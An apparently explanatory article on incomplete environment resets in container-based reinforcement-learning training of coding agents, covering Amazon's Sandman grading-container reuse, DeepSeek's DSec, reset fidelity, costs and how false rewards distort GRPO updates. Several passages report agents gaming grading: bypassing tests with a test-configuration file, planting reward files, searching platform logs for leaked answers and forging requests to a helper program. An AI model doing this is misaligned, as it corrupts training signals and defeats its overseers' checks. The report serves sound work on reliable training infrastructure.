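# Incomplete environment resets in container-based training of AI agents

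## What a reset has to restore and why training systems take shortcuts

An incomplete environment reset is a fault in the training of AI agents in which something left over from one attempt at a task is still present when the next attempt begins. The agents are large language models that use tools to read files, run commands and edit code, and respond to the results. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. One attempt, from its starting state to its score, is an *episode* or *rollout*, and the score is the *reward*.

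The method assumes that the tries are comparable, so each should start from the same state. The *reset* is whatever the system does to restore that state, and *residue* is state from earlier use that survives the reset. A leftover file containing the answer raises the reward for work the model did not do, while a leftover process occupying a network port can lower the reward for work the model did well. The training algorithm receives only the reward value, which does not show whether residue affected it.

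Clean starts are difficult because training needs so many environments. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents. One unit of about 160 machines supplies about 3 million sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model's commands) on a typical day and creates more than 5,000 a second at peak. At that rate, saving a second on each environment is worthwhile, and many ways of doing so avoid starting from scratch.

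### From base image to reward

A task in the style of SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software bugs, consists of a bug report, a code repository as it stood before the fix, and tests that a correct fix should pass. Yan, Wang and colleagues' *Sandman* (2026) describes the steps such a task goes through at Amazon, where their service of the same name creates the environments.

The training system starts a *container* from a *base image*, a read-only package of files that holds an operating system, the software the task depends on and the repository. A container is a group of processes that run on the machine's ordinary kernel, the core of its operating system, but see only their own files, process list and network. The system need not copy the image, because the usual file system stacks the image's read-only layers and puts an empty *writable layer* on top. When a program reads a file,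 it gets the topmost version. When a program changes a file, the changed version goes into the writable layer and the image stays as it was. Huang and colleagues use the same stacking to share one copy of an operating system, a repository and a set of tools among many containers. Deleting the writable layer takes almost no work and undoes every change to the container's own file system at once, but it undoes nothing else.

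Some tasks need stronger isolation than containers provide, because containers share a kernel. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and starts faster than a full virtual machine. Huang and colleagues use microVMs for security exercises, among other things, and accept that they start more slowly and use more memory than containers.

Sandman keeps one shell process alive over the agent's many turns, so the working directory, environment variables and background processes carry over from one command to the next. The agent needs this persistence within an episode. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, the difference between the original repository and the agent's version, and applies it in the *grading container*, a second environment from the same image. The tests run there, and their result becomes the reward.

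Grading in a separate container keeps most of the agent's side effects away from the tests. For example, a package the agent installed won't be in the grading container unless the patch includes it. But a patch can also include files that interfere with grading. An earlier agent at Amazon used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and the trainer now leaves such files out of the patch. The separation helps only if the grading container is also clean, so each episode needs two environments in their proper starting state.

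### Where state can sit

The repository is the obvious place to look for residue. Besides source code, it holds build products, configuration, scripts that run automatically on certain commands, and the project's history. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents in a large collection of environments, notes that reference solutions can leak through version control. Engineers often reset a repository with `git reset`, which can return tracked files to a chosen commit, and `git clean`, which deletes untracked files. Yan and colleagues point out that the two commands together do not restore the whole environment.

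Installed packages are usually stored elsewhere on the disk, and a different version of one library can make a failing test pass or a passing test fail. Home and temporary directories hold settings, startup scripts, credentials and caches. They can also hold the result of an episode. *Avalon-M1* describes a test runner that read its reward from a file the agent could plant. If such a file survived into another episode, the next agent could receive the planted reward without cheating.

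Environment variables are named settings that every program inherits when it starts, and they can come from outside the image. Yan and colleagues estimate that Kubernetes, the cluster software their service ran on, was injecting about 23,400 of them into each new container, mostly because another team's jobs had registered thousands of network services in the same part of the cluster. Running processes are also part of the state, since a program left in the background can hold memory and ports, or rewrite a file after the cleaning script has restored it.

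The platform also adds its own state. In DSec, a helper program inside each sandbox runs the commands and logs their output. Huang and colleagues found agents inspecting those logs for leaked answers and trying to forge requests to the helper.

Some state is outside the container, in shared caches and servers, such as the *package cache* or mirror from which environments fetch software without going to the public internet. The host also has state, including its kernel, disks and current load. An agent in DSec once crashed the kernel, which containers on the same host share, when its text search of the entire file tree reached a directory of kernel information and triggered a bug. The operator cannot restore some state at all. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), on agents that operate phones, gives the example of a social media post, which resetting the device cannot undo.

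### Five ways to supply the next environment

The simplest way to provide a clean environment is to create a new container. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes disposable environments, each started from a task image whose contents the system fetches only as they are needed. The second way is to start containers in advance and keep them unused in a *warm pool* until they are requested. These containers are as clean as new ones, but they may be out of date if the image or a setting has changed since they started. Operators also use "warm" for containers that have already been used, so an environment described as warm is not necessarily fresh.

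The third way is to clean a used environment and reuse it, which restores only what the cleaning procedure covers. DSec runs short, self-contained jobs in reusable containers and follows each job with what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup". On phones, where a full reset takes several minutes, *Darwin Mobile Agent* usually only returns to the home screen between episodes, so files or clipboard contents may carry over to the next episode.

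A system can also restore a *snapshot*, a saved copy of an environment's disk and sometimes of its memory and running processes; *DeltaBox* (2026) covers both. The environment comes back as it was when it was saved, including anything that should not have been there. Finally, a system can pause an environment and resume it. When a training job loses its processors to another job, DSec freezes the job's containers and reclaims their memory; for a microVM, it saves the memory to a snapshot and shuts the machine down. The next request resumes the environment. Resuming is right for continuing the same episode but not for starting a different one, because it would undo none of the changes made so far.

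| Location of state | New container | Prepared, unused | Cleaned and reused | Restored snapshot | Paused and resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, packages, home and temporary files | From the image | From the image | As far as cleaning reaches | As saved | As left |
| Environment variables and processes | Set up at start | Set up at start, some time ago | As far as cleaning reaches | As saved if the snapshot includes memory, otherwise set up at start | As left |
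| Platform logs inside the environment | New | New | As far as cleaning reaches | As saved | As left |
| Shared caches and servers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Host | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last two rows are easy to forget because a new container seems like a fresh start. If an agent writes a file to a package server, the file remains there after the operator deletes the agent's container, and any new container may fetch it. Files in a host directory mounted into several containers also remain, because they are stored outside the writable layer that is deleted with each container. A new microVM has a new kernel, unlike a new container, but it doesn't reset an outside server either.

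### What counts as a faithful reset

*Reset fidelity* is how closely the state after a reset matches the intended starting state, in everything that can affect what the agent sees or how the grader scores it. More strictly, a reset is faithful if, for any sequence of actions the agent might choose, the observations and rewards that follow have the same probabilities as they would from the intended state. The two states may differ in other ways. The definition covers every sequence the agent might choose because the same leftover can matter to one agent and not another. A stray log in an obscure directory doesn't affect an agent that only edits one file and runs the tests, but it may change the behavior of an agent that searches the whole disk. A reset that was good enough for last year's model can therefore fail with one that explores more widely.

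Requiring a reset to restore identical bytes would be a simpler standard, but nobody could meet it, because the clock moves on, the kernel assigns new process IDs, programs write timestamps to their logs, and Python stores compiled copies of the modules it loads. Most of these differences don't affect rewards or any observation that matters, so designers can reset only part of the environment. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a system for agents that use websites and desktops, rebuilds each environment's private state from an unchanging base at every reset and leaves the shared runtime in place. This design is sound as long as the private state includes everything that one episode can change and a later one can observe.

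Even if a reset restores identical files, different execution conditions can change the result. Yan and colleagues graded the reference patches (the known correct fixes) for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, under varying conditions. The verdict on the same patch depended on network access for 11 tasks and on processor limits for another four. Anything that slows the machine can also change what an agent observes, because the agent sees when a command times out. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that episodes in ordinary containers averaged 0.8 to 0.9 timeouts at a 60-second limit, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in a lighter kind of sandbox.

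In the same paper, Yuan and colleagues graded two models' patches for SWE-bench Verified both in the official containers and in their own sandboxes, which use copied directories and small Python environments instead of images. The verdicts differed on 7 patches for one model and 11 for the other. In every case the sandbox passed a patch that the container had failed, and Yuan and colleagues attribute all of these differences to known technical limitations. Their grading procedure does favor passes, because it drops some tests that would not run and counts nine troublesome tasks as passed. The agreement is therefore good evidence that verdicts can stay the same when the underlying files differ, though the few disagreements all raise the sandbox scores.

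All of this assumes that someone has decided what the starting state should be. *Darwin Mobile Agent* disputes that it should be pristine. Real phones are cluttered, and the paper argues that leftover state will make agents more robust. This argument has some merit if the designer wants the agent to learn to handle clutter. But unlike ordinary clutter, state left by earlier attempts at the same tasks may include finished work, and the paper's initial experiments used periodic full resets to keep accumulated state from making the tasks trivial.

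### What a fresh environment costs

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to put a price on the environment alone, leaving out the time that the model spends thinking and the time that grading takes. They write the time for one episode as

T = T(create) + T(ready) + the sum of T(action) over all actions + T(orchestration),

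where the first two terms occur once per episode and the last stands for the overhead of the system that coordinates everything. They then ran fixed sequences of commands on a single container, a hosted sandbox, containers under Kubernetes and a cloud virtual machine, and repeated each test 100 times. The time to a first command varied by a factor of up to 110. On the heaviest workload, which cloned a repository, applied a patch and ran tests, the gap between the virtual machine and the hosted sandbox shrank to about 1.9. An episode of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 on the slowest. Over a million episodes that becomes 6,495 against 11,811 worker-hours, a difference of 5,316.

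All five authors work at Daytona, a company that sells hosted sandboxes. The hosted sandbox in their comparison had the fastest median starts, and they do not name its supplier. This is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it matters less for the general point that small delays add up, since one extra second on each of a million episodes is 278 hours. A more relevant limitation for resets is that the formula has no term for cleaning up, so it covers the overhead of fresh environments but not that of cleaning and reusing old ones. The study also did not measure what survives from one use to the next.

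Graviet and colleagues nevertheless recommend warm pools in stages, with the runtime, the image, the repository and finally the dependencies already in place, and a scheduler that sends each episode to the idle worker closest to the state it needs. A worker may be close to that state because someone prepared it or because an earlier episode left it that way. Both save the same amount of time, but the second carries a greater risk of residue from the earlier episode.

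Yuan and colleagues measured preparation time during training, comparing containers with their own lighter sandbox. With a small model of 3 billion parameters, a container took an average of 88.9 seconds to prepare, about a quarter of a 367-second rollout. The sandbox took 23.6 seconds. Over the training run's 1,600 tasks, with 8 rollouts each, preparation comes to about 316 environment-hours with containers and 84 with the sandbox, though many environments were prepared in parallel. Nearly half of the sandbox's preparation time went to restoring state, which involved unpacking the repository, resetting it to the right commit and unpacking the Python environment. Setting up the isolation took another 35%.

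These averages depend heavily on load. Container preparation took 67 seconds with 64 environments at once and 124 seconds with 256 on the same machine. Over the same range, the lighter sandbox went from 11 seconds to 116, losing nearly all of its advantage until the work was spread over two machines. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11.75 seconds to create each of 1,000 simultaneous sandboxes, with the images already on every machine's disk.

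The machine often does not have the images it needs, and downloading them can take up most of the time spent creating a container. At Amazon, the median creation time for a grading container was 17.4 seconds with a download and 4.1 seconds without. Yuan and colleagues put the size of the images for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at 605 gigabytes. In one week, DSec's containers used 82.8 terabytes of images and repositories, much more than any single machine could store. Downloads also fail. *RollArt* (2025), which describes a training system in production, reports long failures in preparing environments in 7 of 60 training iterations and names image downloads and unstable networks as causes. After the system's engineers made clients check a cache first, more than 99.99% of preparations finished within a minute.

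Caching images is also a shortcut, but a fairly safe one, because episodes read a cached image and don't write to it. Huang and colleagues saved time in a similar way by starting 8,192 containers that fetched only the parts of their images they used. The whole job finished in about 35 minutes, while downloading complete images first took over an hour. Each container still began with an empty writable layer. Saving time puts the fidelity of a reset at risk only when the system keeps something that an episode could have changed.

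### What one wrong reward does

How much a single false verdict matters depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards. Several of the systems above use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and scores each rollout against the rest of its group. The score, called the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

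A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely, and a negative one less likely. Yuan and colleagues use groups of eight rollouts. On a hard task, each rollout in such a group might receive a reward of 1 for passing the tests or 0 for failing.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the formula would divide zero by zero. In practice the advantages are zero. Peng and colleagues complain of such groups because the operator runs eight long rollouts and gets no update.

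If residue turns one of the eight failures into a pass, the mean becomes 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation becomes √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The false success receives an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the other seven rollouts receives (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. The group should have produced no update, but it now pushes the model strongly toward whatever the lucky rollout did and mildly away from seven attempts that were no worse. An advantage of +2.65 is the largest that a group of eight can produce with pass-or-fail rewards. In general, a lone success among *G* rollouts receives √(*G* − 1), so the push toward a single false success is stronger in a larger group.

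The same error does less harm in a group that already has both outcomes. With four true passes and four true failures, the advantages are +1 and −1. If one failure is wrongly scored as a pass, its advantage rises from −1 to about +0.77, the true passes drop to the same +0.77, and the three remaining failures fall to −1.29. That rollout's advantage now has the wrong sign, but the other seven keep the correct one. False successes therefore do the most harm on tasks the model almost never solves. If one attempt in a thousand truly succeeded at a task and residue produced a false pass equally often, only 0.1% of verdicts would be wrong, but about half of the successes from which the model learns that task would be false.

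If all eight rollouts find the same leftover answer on a shared server and pass, their rewards are again equal and the group yields no update. If only some find it, those rollouts receive positive advantages, and the algorithm may reinforce the search that led them to the answer. Reused containers tend to produce this uneven pattern because some rollouts in a group may get a used container while others get a new one.

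## Amazon's Sandman: grading containers cleaned and used again

Sandman, the Amazon service that creates environments for coding agents and for the tests that grade them, is the best source of measurements on cleaned and reused containers. In their October 2026 paper, Yan and colleagues report that Sandman created 3.13 million environments for 122 training runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 per run, all in new containers. Sandman can also prepare containers in advance and clean used ones for another grading, but the production runs did neither, so the evidence on reuse comes from controlled trials on the same cluster.

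Keeping containers is attractive because requests arrive in bursts. One group of runs created 1.8 environments a second on average and 132 in its busiest second. Kubernetes has to approve each new container, find a machine for it and give it a network address, and any of these steps can stall while processors sit idle. Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a tutorial for the company's own cluster service, claims that the delay from starting a container for every task makes high-frequency reinforcement learning impossible. Amazon's 122 runs are evidence against a claim that strong, though in one group about 40,000 of 453,000 attempts failed to get a working environment, nearly all because the services that approve new containers were unreachable.

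### Unused containers and used ones

Sandman starts its warm containers ahead of demand and runs no patch or test in them until a grader requests one. Each container holds the image and starting commit of a single task and can serve only that task. When a request comes, Sandman checks that the container is healthy and has the right processors, memory and workspace, then hands it over and starts a replacement. It deletes containers whose task nobody has requested for a set time.

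Reused containers go back into the same pool after grading a patch. Sandman reuses only grading containers, and in all the trials the agents worked in new ones. The reset therefore has to undo one patch and one test run, which is less than an agent might do over many turns. But a model wrote the patch, and the tests run it as root, the user with full rights inside the container, so it could change almost anything there.

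Each container serves only one task, so the next patch it grades is another attempt at that task, possibly from the same group of eight rollouts whose rewards the algorithm compares. The tests and packages are also the same, which gives anything left after cleaning the best chance of changing a verdict.

### Why two Git commands are not enough

`git reset` and `git clean` can leave files behind even inside the repository. According to Git's manual, `git clean` skips untracked directories and any file on the project's ignore list unless given extra options. Ignore lists usually include build products, so a compiled module from the last patch can survive a cleaning done without those options. The next test run may then load it instead of the module it should have built.

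Even with every option switched on, the two commands leave the rest of the disk unchanged. For example, a file ending in `.pth` in Python's directory of installed packages can contain import lines. The documentation of Python's *site* module explains that these lines run whenever Python starts, whether or not the program needs the module they load. If a patch's tests leave such a file behind, it can alter every later test run in that container even though the repository looks clean. Neither command resets the directory where Git keeps hooks, the scripts it runs automatically. Git also cannot reset environment variables, the time zone or background processes.

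Git can also undo too much. Some task images contain uncommitted edits to tracked files, and `git reset --hard` discards such edits, according to Git's manual. The container then matches the commit but not the image, which is the intended starting state. In a short run that Yan and colleagues used to check the current version of Sandman, 6 of 23 tasks had such edits. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks made for training.

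### The check, step by step

Every Sandman container includes a small helper program that runs commands and transfers files. When the container is created, this program records a *baseline*, a description of the parts of the container that Yan and colleagues had seen graders change. Recording it takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds and at most 64 MiB of storage.

| Part of the container | Included in the baseline | Left out |
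|---|---|---|
| Repository | Files, hooks and configuration | – |
| Installed packages | Package metadata and path files such as `.pth` | Files more than two levels deep, unless the operator turns on a deeper check |
| System, home and temporary directories | Selected files | All other files |
| Running state | Environment variables, time zone, processes | Shared memory, unless the operator turns on a deeper check |
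| File-system attributes | – | Directory permissions, extended attributes, access-control lists |

The container then grades a patch. After the tests finish, the helper compares the current state with the baseline and undoes any differences it finds. It can put back the original bytes of a changed file or kill a process that was not running at the start. Sandman's ordinary cleanup kills the whole group of processes that a command started, but a program can leave that group by opening its own session. In one of eight test scenarios, a process escaped this way, and the helper found it by comparing against the baseline and killed it.

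After restoring the differences, the helper checks the container again. If the restoration or the second check fails, Sandman deletes the container, and a later grading uses a fresh one. The median check time ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 seconds across trials. Graders don't wait for the check, because it runs between one grading and the next request.

Two more rules limit the damage if the check misses something. Sandman reuses a container at most eight times, so no container grades more than nine patches. It also retires a container that returns no verdict, or whose verdict contradicts an earlier one for the same patch and tests, even if the earlier one came from a different container. Comparing verdicts can catch a fault that nobody anticipated, but only when there is an earlier verdict on an identical patch.

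The trainer also screens the tasks before training. For each task, the reference patch must pass twice and an empty patch must fail twice in fresh containers. If the operator has enabled reuse, both patches must do the same in reused containers. This should catch a task whose own tests reliably spoil the container, and it takes between 0.06 and 0.14 container-hours per task.

### Planted residue and ordinary use

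To test the check, Yan and colleagues graded real patches and deliberately left residue in some of the containers. They ran three arms, each with 787 gradings on 86 task instances. One arm cleaned its containers with a plain reset, and another used checked reuse. They do not describe the third, which presumably used fresh containers to establish the correct verdicts.

With the plain reset, 64 of the 787 outcomes (8.1%) were wrong, including all 60 from gradings run after the team had poisoned the container. Checked reuse produced no wrong outcomes on 86 instances, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 3.4% on the failure rate per instance. This bound does not apply to individual gradings, because repeated gradings of one task are not independent.

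The paper does not explain the other four errors, which came from the 727 gradings that did not follow a poisoning. Residue left naturally by the real patches may have caused them. Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, could also be the cause, though checked reuse had no such errors in the same number of gradings. Four errors are too few to tell which explanation is right. The paper also does not separate false passes from false failures, which affect training differently.

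The 60 out of 60 result shows that residue can survive a plain reset and change a verdict. It doesn't measure how often this happens in training, because the team chose what to leave behind. The result of zero for checked reuse is strongest for the kinds of residue the team had already thought of, because the same people planted the residue and designed the check.

Yan and colleagues separately tested ordinary use by comparing three pairs of training runs, with 40 training steps per run and 33,656 rollouts in all. In each pair, one run used every warm container once and the other reused containers up to eight times with the check. They then used *shadow grading*, scoring the same patch a second time in a fresh container. The two verdicts agreed for 3,642 of 3,646 gradings in reused containers. When the first container was also fresh, they agreed in all 2,103 cases. None of the four disagreements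 points to residue that the check had missed. Three came from one container with an unexplained fault in pytest, the program that ran the tests, and the fourth came from a flaky test.

To see why the two experiments give such different rates, it helps to write the chance of a wrong verdict as a product:

P(wrong verdict) = P(a grading leaves residue) × P(the reset does not remove it) × P(it changes the next verdict).

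Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it. In the poisoned cases, the first factor was 1 by design, and the results imply that the other two were also about 1 under a plain reset. In ordinary training, the first factor is smaller, and so is the third, because much of what a test run leaves behind is harmless.

The middle factor also differed, because the ordinary-use comparison had no arm with a plain reset. The 3,642 agreements therefore support checked reuse but do not show how a plain reset would have done on the same patches. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks in the comparison was known to be sensitive to reuse, so the comparison does not show that the check was needed.

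The natural rate also depends on the model, because a model that learned to tamper with its tests would leave harmful residue more often. Amazon's runs showed little sign of this. The team searched 72,496 different patches for edits to test-configuration files, and only ten of the patches that had earned a reward contained one. On inspection, none of these edits had changed a verdict. The search left out most runs from the two largest groups, so it doesn't rule out tampering in those runs.

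### When the check could not repair a container

The check forced Sandman to use a fresh container in 8 of 64,199 cases (0.012%) on SWE-bench Verified and in 593 of 2,505 (23.7%) on SWE-Gym. Most of the SWE-Gym failures involved changed package metadata or rebuilt artifacts, which are files that a build produces, such as compiled modules. Building the same source twice can produce different bytes, so many of the discarded containers may have been harmless. Deleting them is the cautious choice because comparing a container with a baseline can't show whether a rebuild was harmful.

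These numbers count only the residue that Sandman found and could not repair. If the helper restored every file that a test run had changed, the container went back into the pool and was not counted. Residue in places that the check does not cover is also missing. The paper gives no figure for successful repairs, so the share of gradings that left something behind could be far higher than 8 in 64,199.

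The failure rate on SWE-Gym was about 1,900 times the rate on SWE-bench Verified, although both collections consist of Python repositories with tests. An operator who measured reuse on one collection and then added tasks from the other would have badly misjudged how many containers could return to the pool.

### What the check missed

Because of the omissions in the table, the checks can miss real faults. For example, if a test overwrites a source file deep inside an installed library, the package's metadata still gives the same name and version, so the standard check can pass while later tests run the altered code. The deeper check is meant to cover this case. Neither check would detect a change to a directory's permissions, which could make a later test fail by preventing it from writing its output.

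Yan and colleagues also found that an early version of the check missed changes to files that were already modified in the image. The check relied on Git's status, which lists the files that differ from the commit. If the image contains an edited settings file, that file is on the list from the start, so the list stays the same when a patch edits it again. The reset also failed to return these files to their original state in the image. The team fixed both problems by recording a fingerprint of each file's contents and restoring the original bytes, and confirmed the fix on two images. The fault had prevented some patches from applying, but it had not changed any of the labels used in training.

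Another early version deleted the task's repository when it wiped the workspace. This made the container useless, and Sandman had to supply a fresh one. The mistake was easy to notice, unlike a reset that leaves too much behind.

One container was faulty before its first use. Sandman reused it three times, and four patches wrongly received a score of zero. It appears to be the same container that caused three of the four disagreements in the ordinary-use comparison. The check could not have helped, because the baseline included the fault and any restoration would have brought it back. Nobody knows what the fault was, because the container was gone before anyone could inspect it. The fault was not residue, since no earlier episode had caused it, but reuse increased the number of gradings it could spoil from one to as many as nine, given the limit of eight reuses.

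The retirement rule is aimed at such cases, with mixed results. It retired two of three faulty containers early, missed faults when there was no earlier verdict to contradict, and discarded three healthy containers after flaky results. In a replay of 69,812 recorded gradings, it prevented three wrong labels and increased the number of containers created for SWE-Gym by 0.12%. A stricter rule retired 135 healthy containers and increased the number created by 18.7%. The milder rule seems the better choice when so few labels are wrong.

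Some of the exposure was outside the container, so resetting the container's files could not fix it. A cloud machine can query a *metadata service*, a local address that supplies information about the machine and often temporary credentials for the operator's account. Google's tutorial warns that model-written code in a Kubernetes container can use this service to steal the machine's credentials. On Amazon's cluster, containers without a block on outgoing traffic could obtain the tokens needed to query the service, and two of the four groups of production runs had no such block. The team chose not to test whether the tokens led to usable credentials. Current SWE jobs block outgoing traffic by default, but other containers on the cluster without this block remain exposed.

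In a live check, an unrelated container could also run commands without a password inside Sandman's environments, including those whose outgoing traffic was blocked. Another job could therefore have altered a grading container after its reset succeeded. Yan and colleagues did not observe anyone doing this, but they had no audit that would have revealed it. Sandman now requires a separate token for each environment and limits which machines can connect.

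### Fresh containers can also give wrong rewards

Different results from two containers are evidence of residue only if the containers ran under the same conditions. Yan and colleagues varied eight conditions in their census of SWE-bench Verified, which found 15 condition-dependent tasks. The conditions included network access, the memory limit, the time zone and the user account that runs the tests. Each had two settings, giving 256 possible combinations. The team tested 16, chosen so that the effect of each condition could be distinguished from the effect of any other condition and the joint effect of any pair. They graded each reference patch twice under each of the 16.

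Besides those 15 tasks, two failed consistently because of how their images had been built, two were flaky, and the other 481 gave stable verdicts. In a separate census of 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks, 115 (4.8%) had verdicts that depended on the conditions. Memory alone changed some verdicts, with 22 tasks from the modin library running out of memory at 8 GiB but passing at 16 GiB.

For this reason, Sandman now reads the main conditions inside each grading container and compares them with those the job declared. In one set of 7,514 readings, 85 containers had mismatched memory values, with one value at 8 GiB and the other at 16 GiB. The same difference determines the outcome of the modin tasks. Without this comparison, a verdict changed by a memory setting could be wrongly attributed to residue during shadow grading.

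Faulty tests can also produce wrong rewards. For two SWE-bench Verified tasks, both from the web framework Django, an empty patch passed the official tests. In the largest group of production runs, between 19.0% and 22.9% of the rewarded patches on these tasks failed stricter tests. These patches made up 0.31% to 0.37% of all labels in that group, and all of them came from containers that had never been used before. In the ordinary-use comparison, results from reused and fresh containers differed in 0.11% of cases. This suggests that the two faulty test suites put more wrong rewards into training than checked reuse would have.

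### What reuse saved and what it cost

In the ordinary-use comparison, checked reuse lowered the number of containers created per grading by 29% (95% confidence interval 22% to 36%). If every container had graded nine patches, the reduction would have been 89%. The gap is probably due to timing. In one group of runs, about 80% of repeat requests for the same image came within ten seconds of the previous one. When several patches for one task need grading at once, a container still running tests cannot take the next patch, and after the burst the used containers may expire before more work arrives.

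The 29% saving is also measured against warm containers that Sandman used once, and a warm pool creates many containers that go unused. In an earlier validation run with reuse switched on, the pool created 891 containers, 450 of which were never used, to serve 789 requests. Creating one container per request would have required about 789.

Idle containers also cost money, because Sandman reserves their full processor and memory allowance. Yan and colleagues replayed eight recorded workloads under different policies. Reuse took between 2% and 60% more container-hours than using each warm container once, and creating each grading container on demand took the fewest. The team also detected no training speedup from reuse. The average training step was 3.0 seconds longer with reuse, but the interval around that estimate ran from 15.5 seconds shorter to 21.6 seconds longer.

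Even warm containers that had not been used before were hard to justify. In another three pairs of runs, these containers cut the typical wait for a grading container from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. The total processor time reserved for environments rose to 2.46 times its former level, mostly because containers sat idle. After the first step, training steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with an interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. Replays suggest that deleting idle containers after 300 seconds, instead of the trial's 2,100, would halve the idle time and still serve about 95% of requests from the pool.

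The large cut in waiting had little effect because the trainer doesn't stop for each grading, but updates the model from finished rollouts while others are still running. Waiting for fresh grading containers took up between 4.5% and 6.8% of training time, so faster containers could have gained little more than a few percent. Warm containers reduced this share to between 1% and 2%.

Sandman therefore creates fresh containers by default and offers warm pools and reuse as options. The paper's reasons are mostly about cost, and its residue results alone would not have ruled out reuse with checks. Amazon's grading containers usually start in a few seconds, so reuse saved little and added a risk. An operator whose containers take minutes to start might prefer to pay for idle ones, since Yan and colleagues estimate that environments cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors used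 in the same runs.

### A lower score with several possible causes

Yan and colleagues trained six pairs of models for 150 steps each, following a plan fixed in advance, and tested them on 112 tasks kept out of training. One model in each pair was trained with the original grading system, and the other with a package of changes that included checked reuse. The models trained with the package succeeded on 46.11% of attempts on average, compared with 48.44% for the others, a difference of 2.33 percentage points. The package did worse in five pairs and tied in one. Because the package included other changes, the comparison doesn't show whether reuse itself harmed learning.

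The statistical evidence for a difference is moderate. The 95% interval, 0.43 to 4.22 points lower, excludes zero, but an exact test based only on the possible signs of the differences gives p = 0.0625. That is the smallest value this test can give with five pairs that differ, because the two sign patterns in which all five agree have a combined probability of 2/32. Even if the difference is real, we cannot conclude from the experiment that reuse caused it.

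The package's screening step also removed three of the 89 training tasks. Those three supplied 2.5% of the graded labels that the other models learned from, and two of them were the Django tasks whose tests accept an empty patch. The models' training data therefore differed somewhat in both content and reliability.

It also changed the timing. The team capped the pool at 32 containers and let it add only 0.3 containers a second, so 50.9% of gradings had to wait for a new container, for a median of 38.6 seconds. Waiting for grading containers took up 13.3% of training time, compared with 4.5% under the original system. Because the trainer learns from whichever groups of rollouts finish first, such delays can change which rollouts the model learns from, and in what order, even when every verdict is correct. A pool with looser limits might not have had this effect. The package also added authentication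 to the pooled containers.

The experiment can partly test only one of the explanations, that residue caused wrong rewards, because the team graded every patch from a reused container again in a fresh one. The two verdicts disagreed only four times in the whole experiment, always on flaky tests, and one of those disagreements came from a container that had not been used before. So few errors seem unlikely to have lowered the score by two points. The three earlier pairs of runs, which differed only in reuse, might have settled the question, but Yan and colleagues report no scores on held-out tasks for them.

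## DeepSeek's DSec: pre-created containers and environments saved from used sandboxes

DeepSeek's DSec platform reuses containers for some of its work and saves used sandboxes as starting points for new tasks. DeepSeek has run its agent training and evaluation on DSec since its V3.2 model, and one unit of the platform supplies about 3 million sandboxes a day. Huang and colleagues describe both practices in their September 2026 report but publish no measurements of residue, so unlike the Amazon paper, the report is mainly evidence about design.

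The platform offers four kinds of environment, and the training software picks one for each job.

| Kind | Typical work | Starting state | After the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | Programming-contest problems, compilation, programs for graphics processors | A container that is already running and may have run other jobs | DSec cleans the container and keeps it |
| Container | Software engineering, general tool use | Read-only layers under a new writable layer | DSec stops it and releases its resources |
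| MicroVM | Security tasks, computer use | Read-only layers and a writable disk, or a snapshot | DSec stops it and releases its resources |
| Full virtual machine | Android, graphics, complete commercial operating systems | A prepared image or snapshot | DSec stops it and releases its resources |

Only function calls depend on cleaning. The other three depend on whether the image or snapshot was clean when someone made it.

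### Short jobs in containers that stay running

A function call runs a short piece of code that needs nothing from earlier calls. The caller sends the code and its dependency files, and DSec runs them in an existing container, which saves the time of creating one. Huang and colleagues note that a small set of these containers serves many calls, so each container must run many jobs. They mention no limit on how many jobs a container can run, whereas Sandman let a container grade at most nine patches.

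When a job ends, the platform carries out "best-effort cleanup of task state", meaning that it tries to remove what the job left but doesn't guarantee it. The paper doesn't define "task state" or list the places the cleanup covers. In the other kinds of sandbox, a helper program kills the processes a session started when that session closes. Function calls don't use this helper, so their cleanup must deal with leftover processes some other way.

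This design is easier to justify for short jobs than it would be for software engineering. Each short job brings its own code and dependencies, so it is meant to start in a nearly empty environment, and emptying a directory is simpler than restoring a repository with uncommitted edits. Most leftovers from an unrelated job would also be harmless.

The risk is greater when several attempts at the same problem arrive together, as they do when the training algorithm compares a group of rollouts. Suppose one attempt leaves a compiled program in the working directory, the cleanup misses it, and the next attempt in that container fails to compile. The tests could then run the first attempt's program and count the result as the second's. Huang and colleagues do not describe any rule that keeps attempts at the same problem in separate containers.

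State can also remain between the graphics processor jobs that DSec uses to measure how fast a model's code runs. In "exclusive" mode, a container reserves its share of a processor for as long as the container exists, which keeps other containers from disturbing the timing. This mode does not separate successive jobs in the same container, so files or cached results that affect speed could carry over from one job to the next.

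DSec also keeps a pool of Python processes that have already loaded their libraries. If a process serves more than one job and the first job replaces a library function, the second job would still get the replacement, even if the cleanup deleted every file. Discarding each process after one job would prevent this, but the paper doesn't specify whether DSec does so.

### New writable layers over shared files

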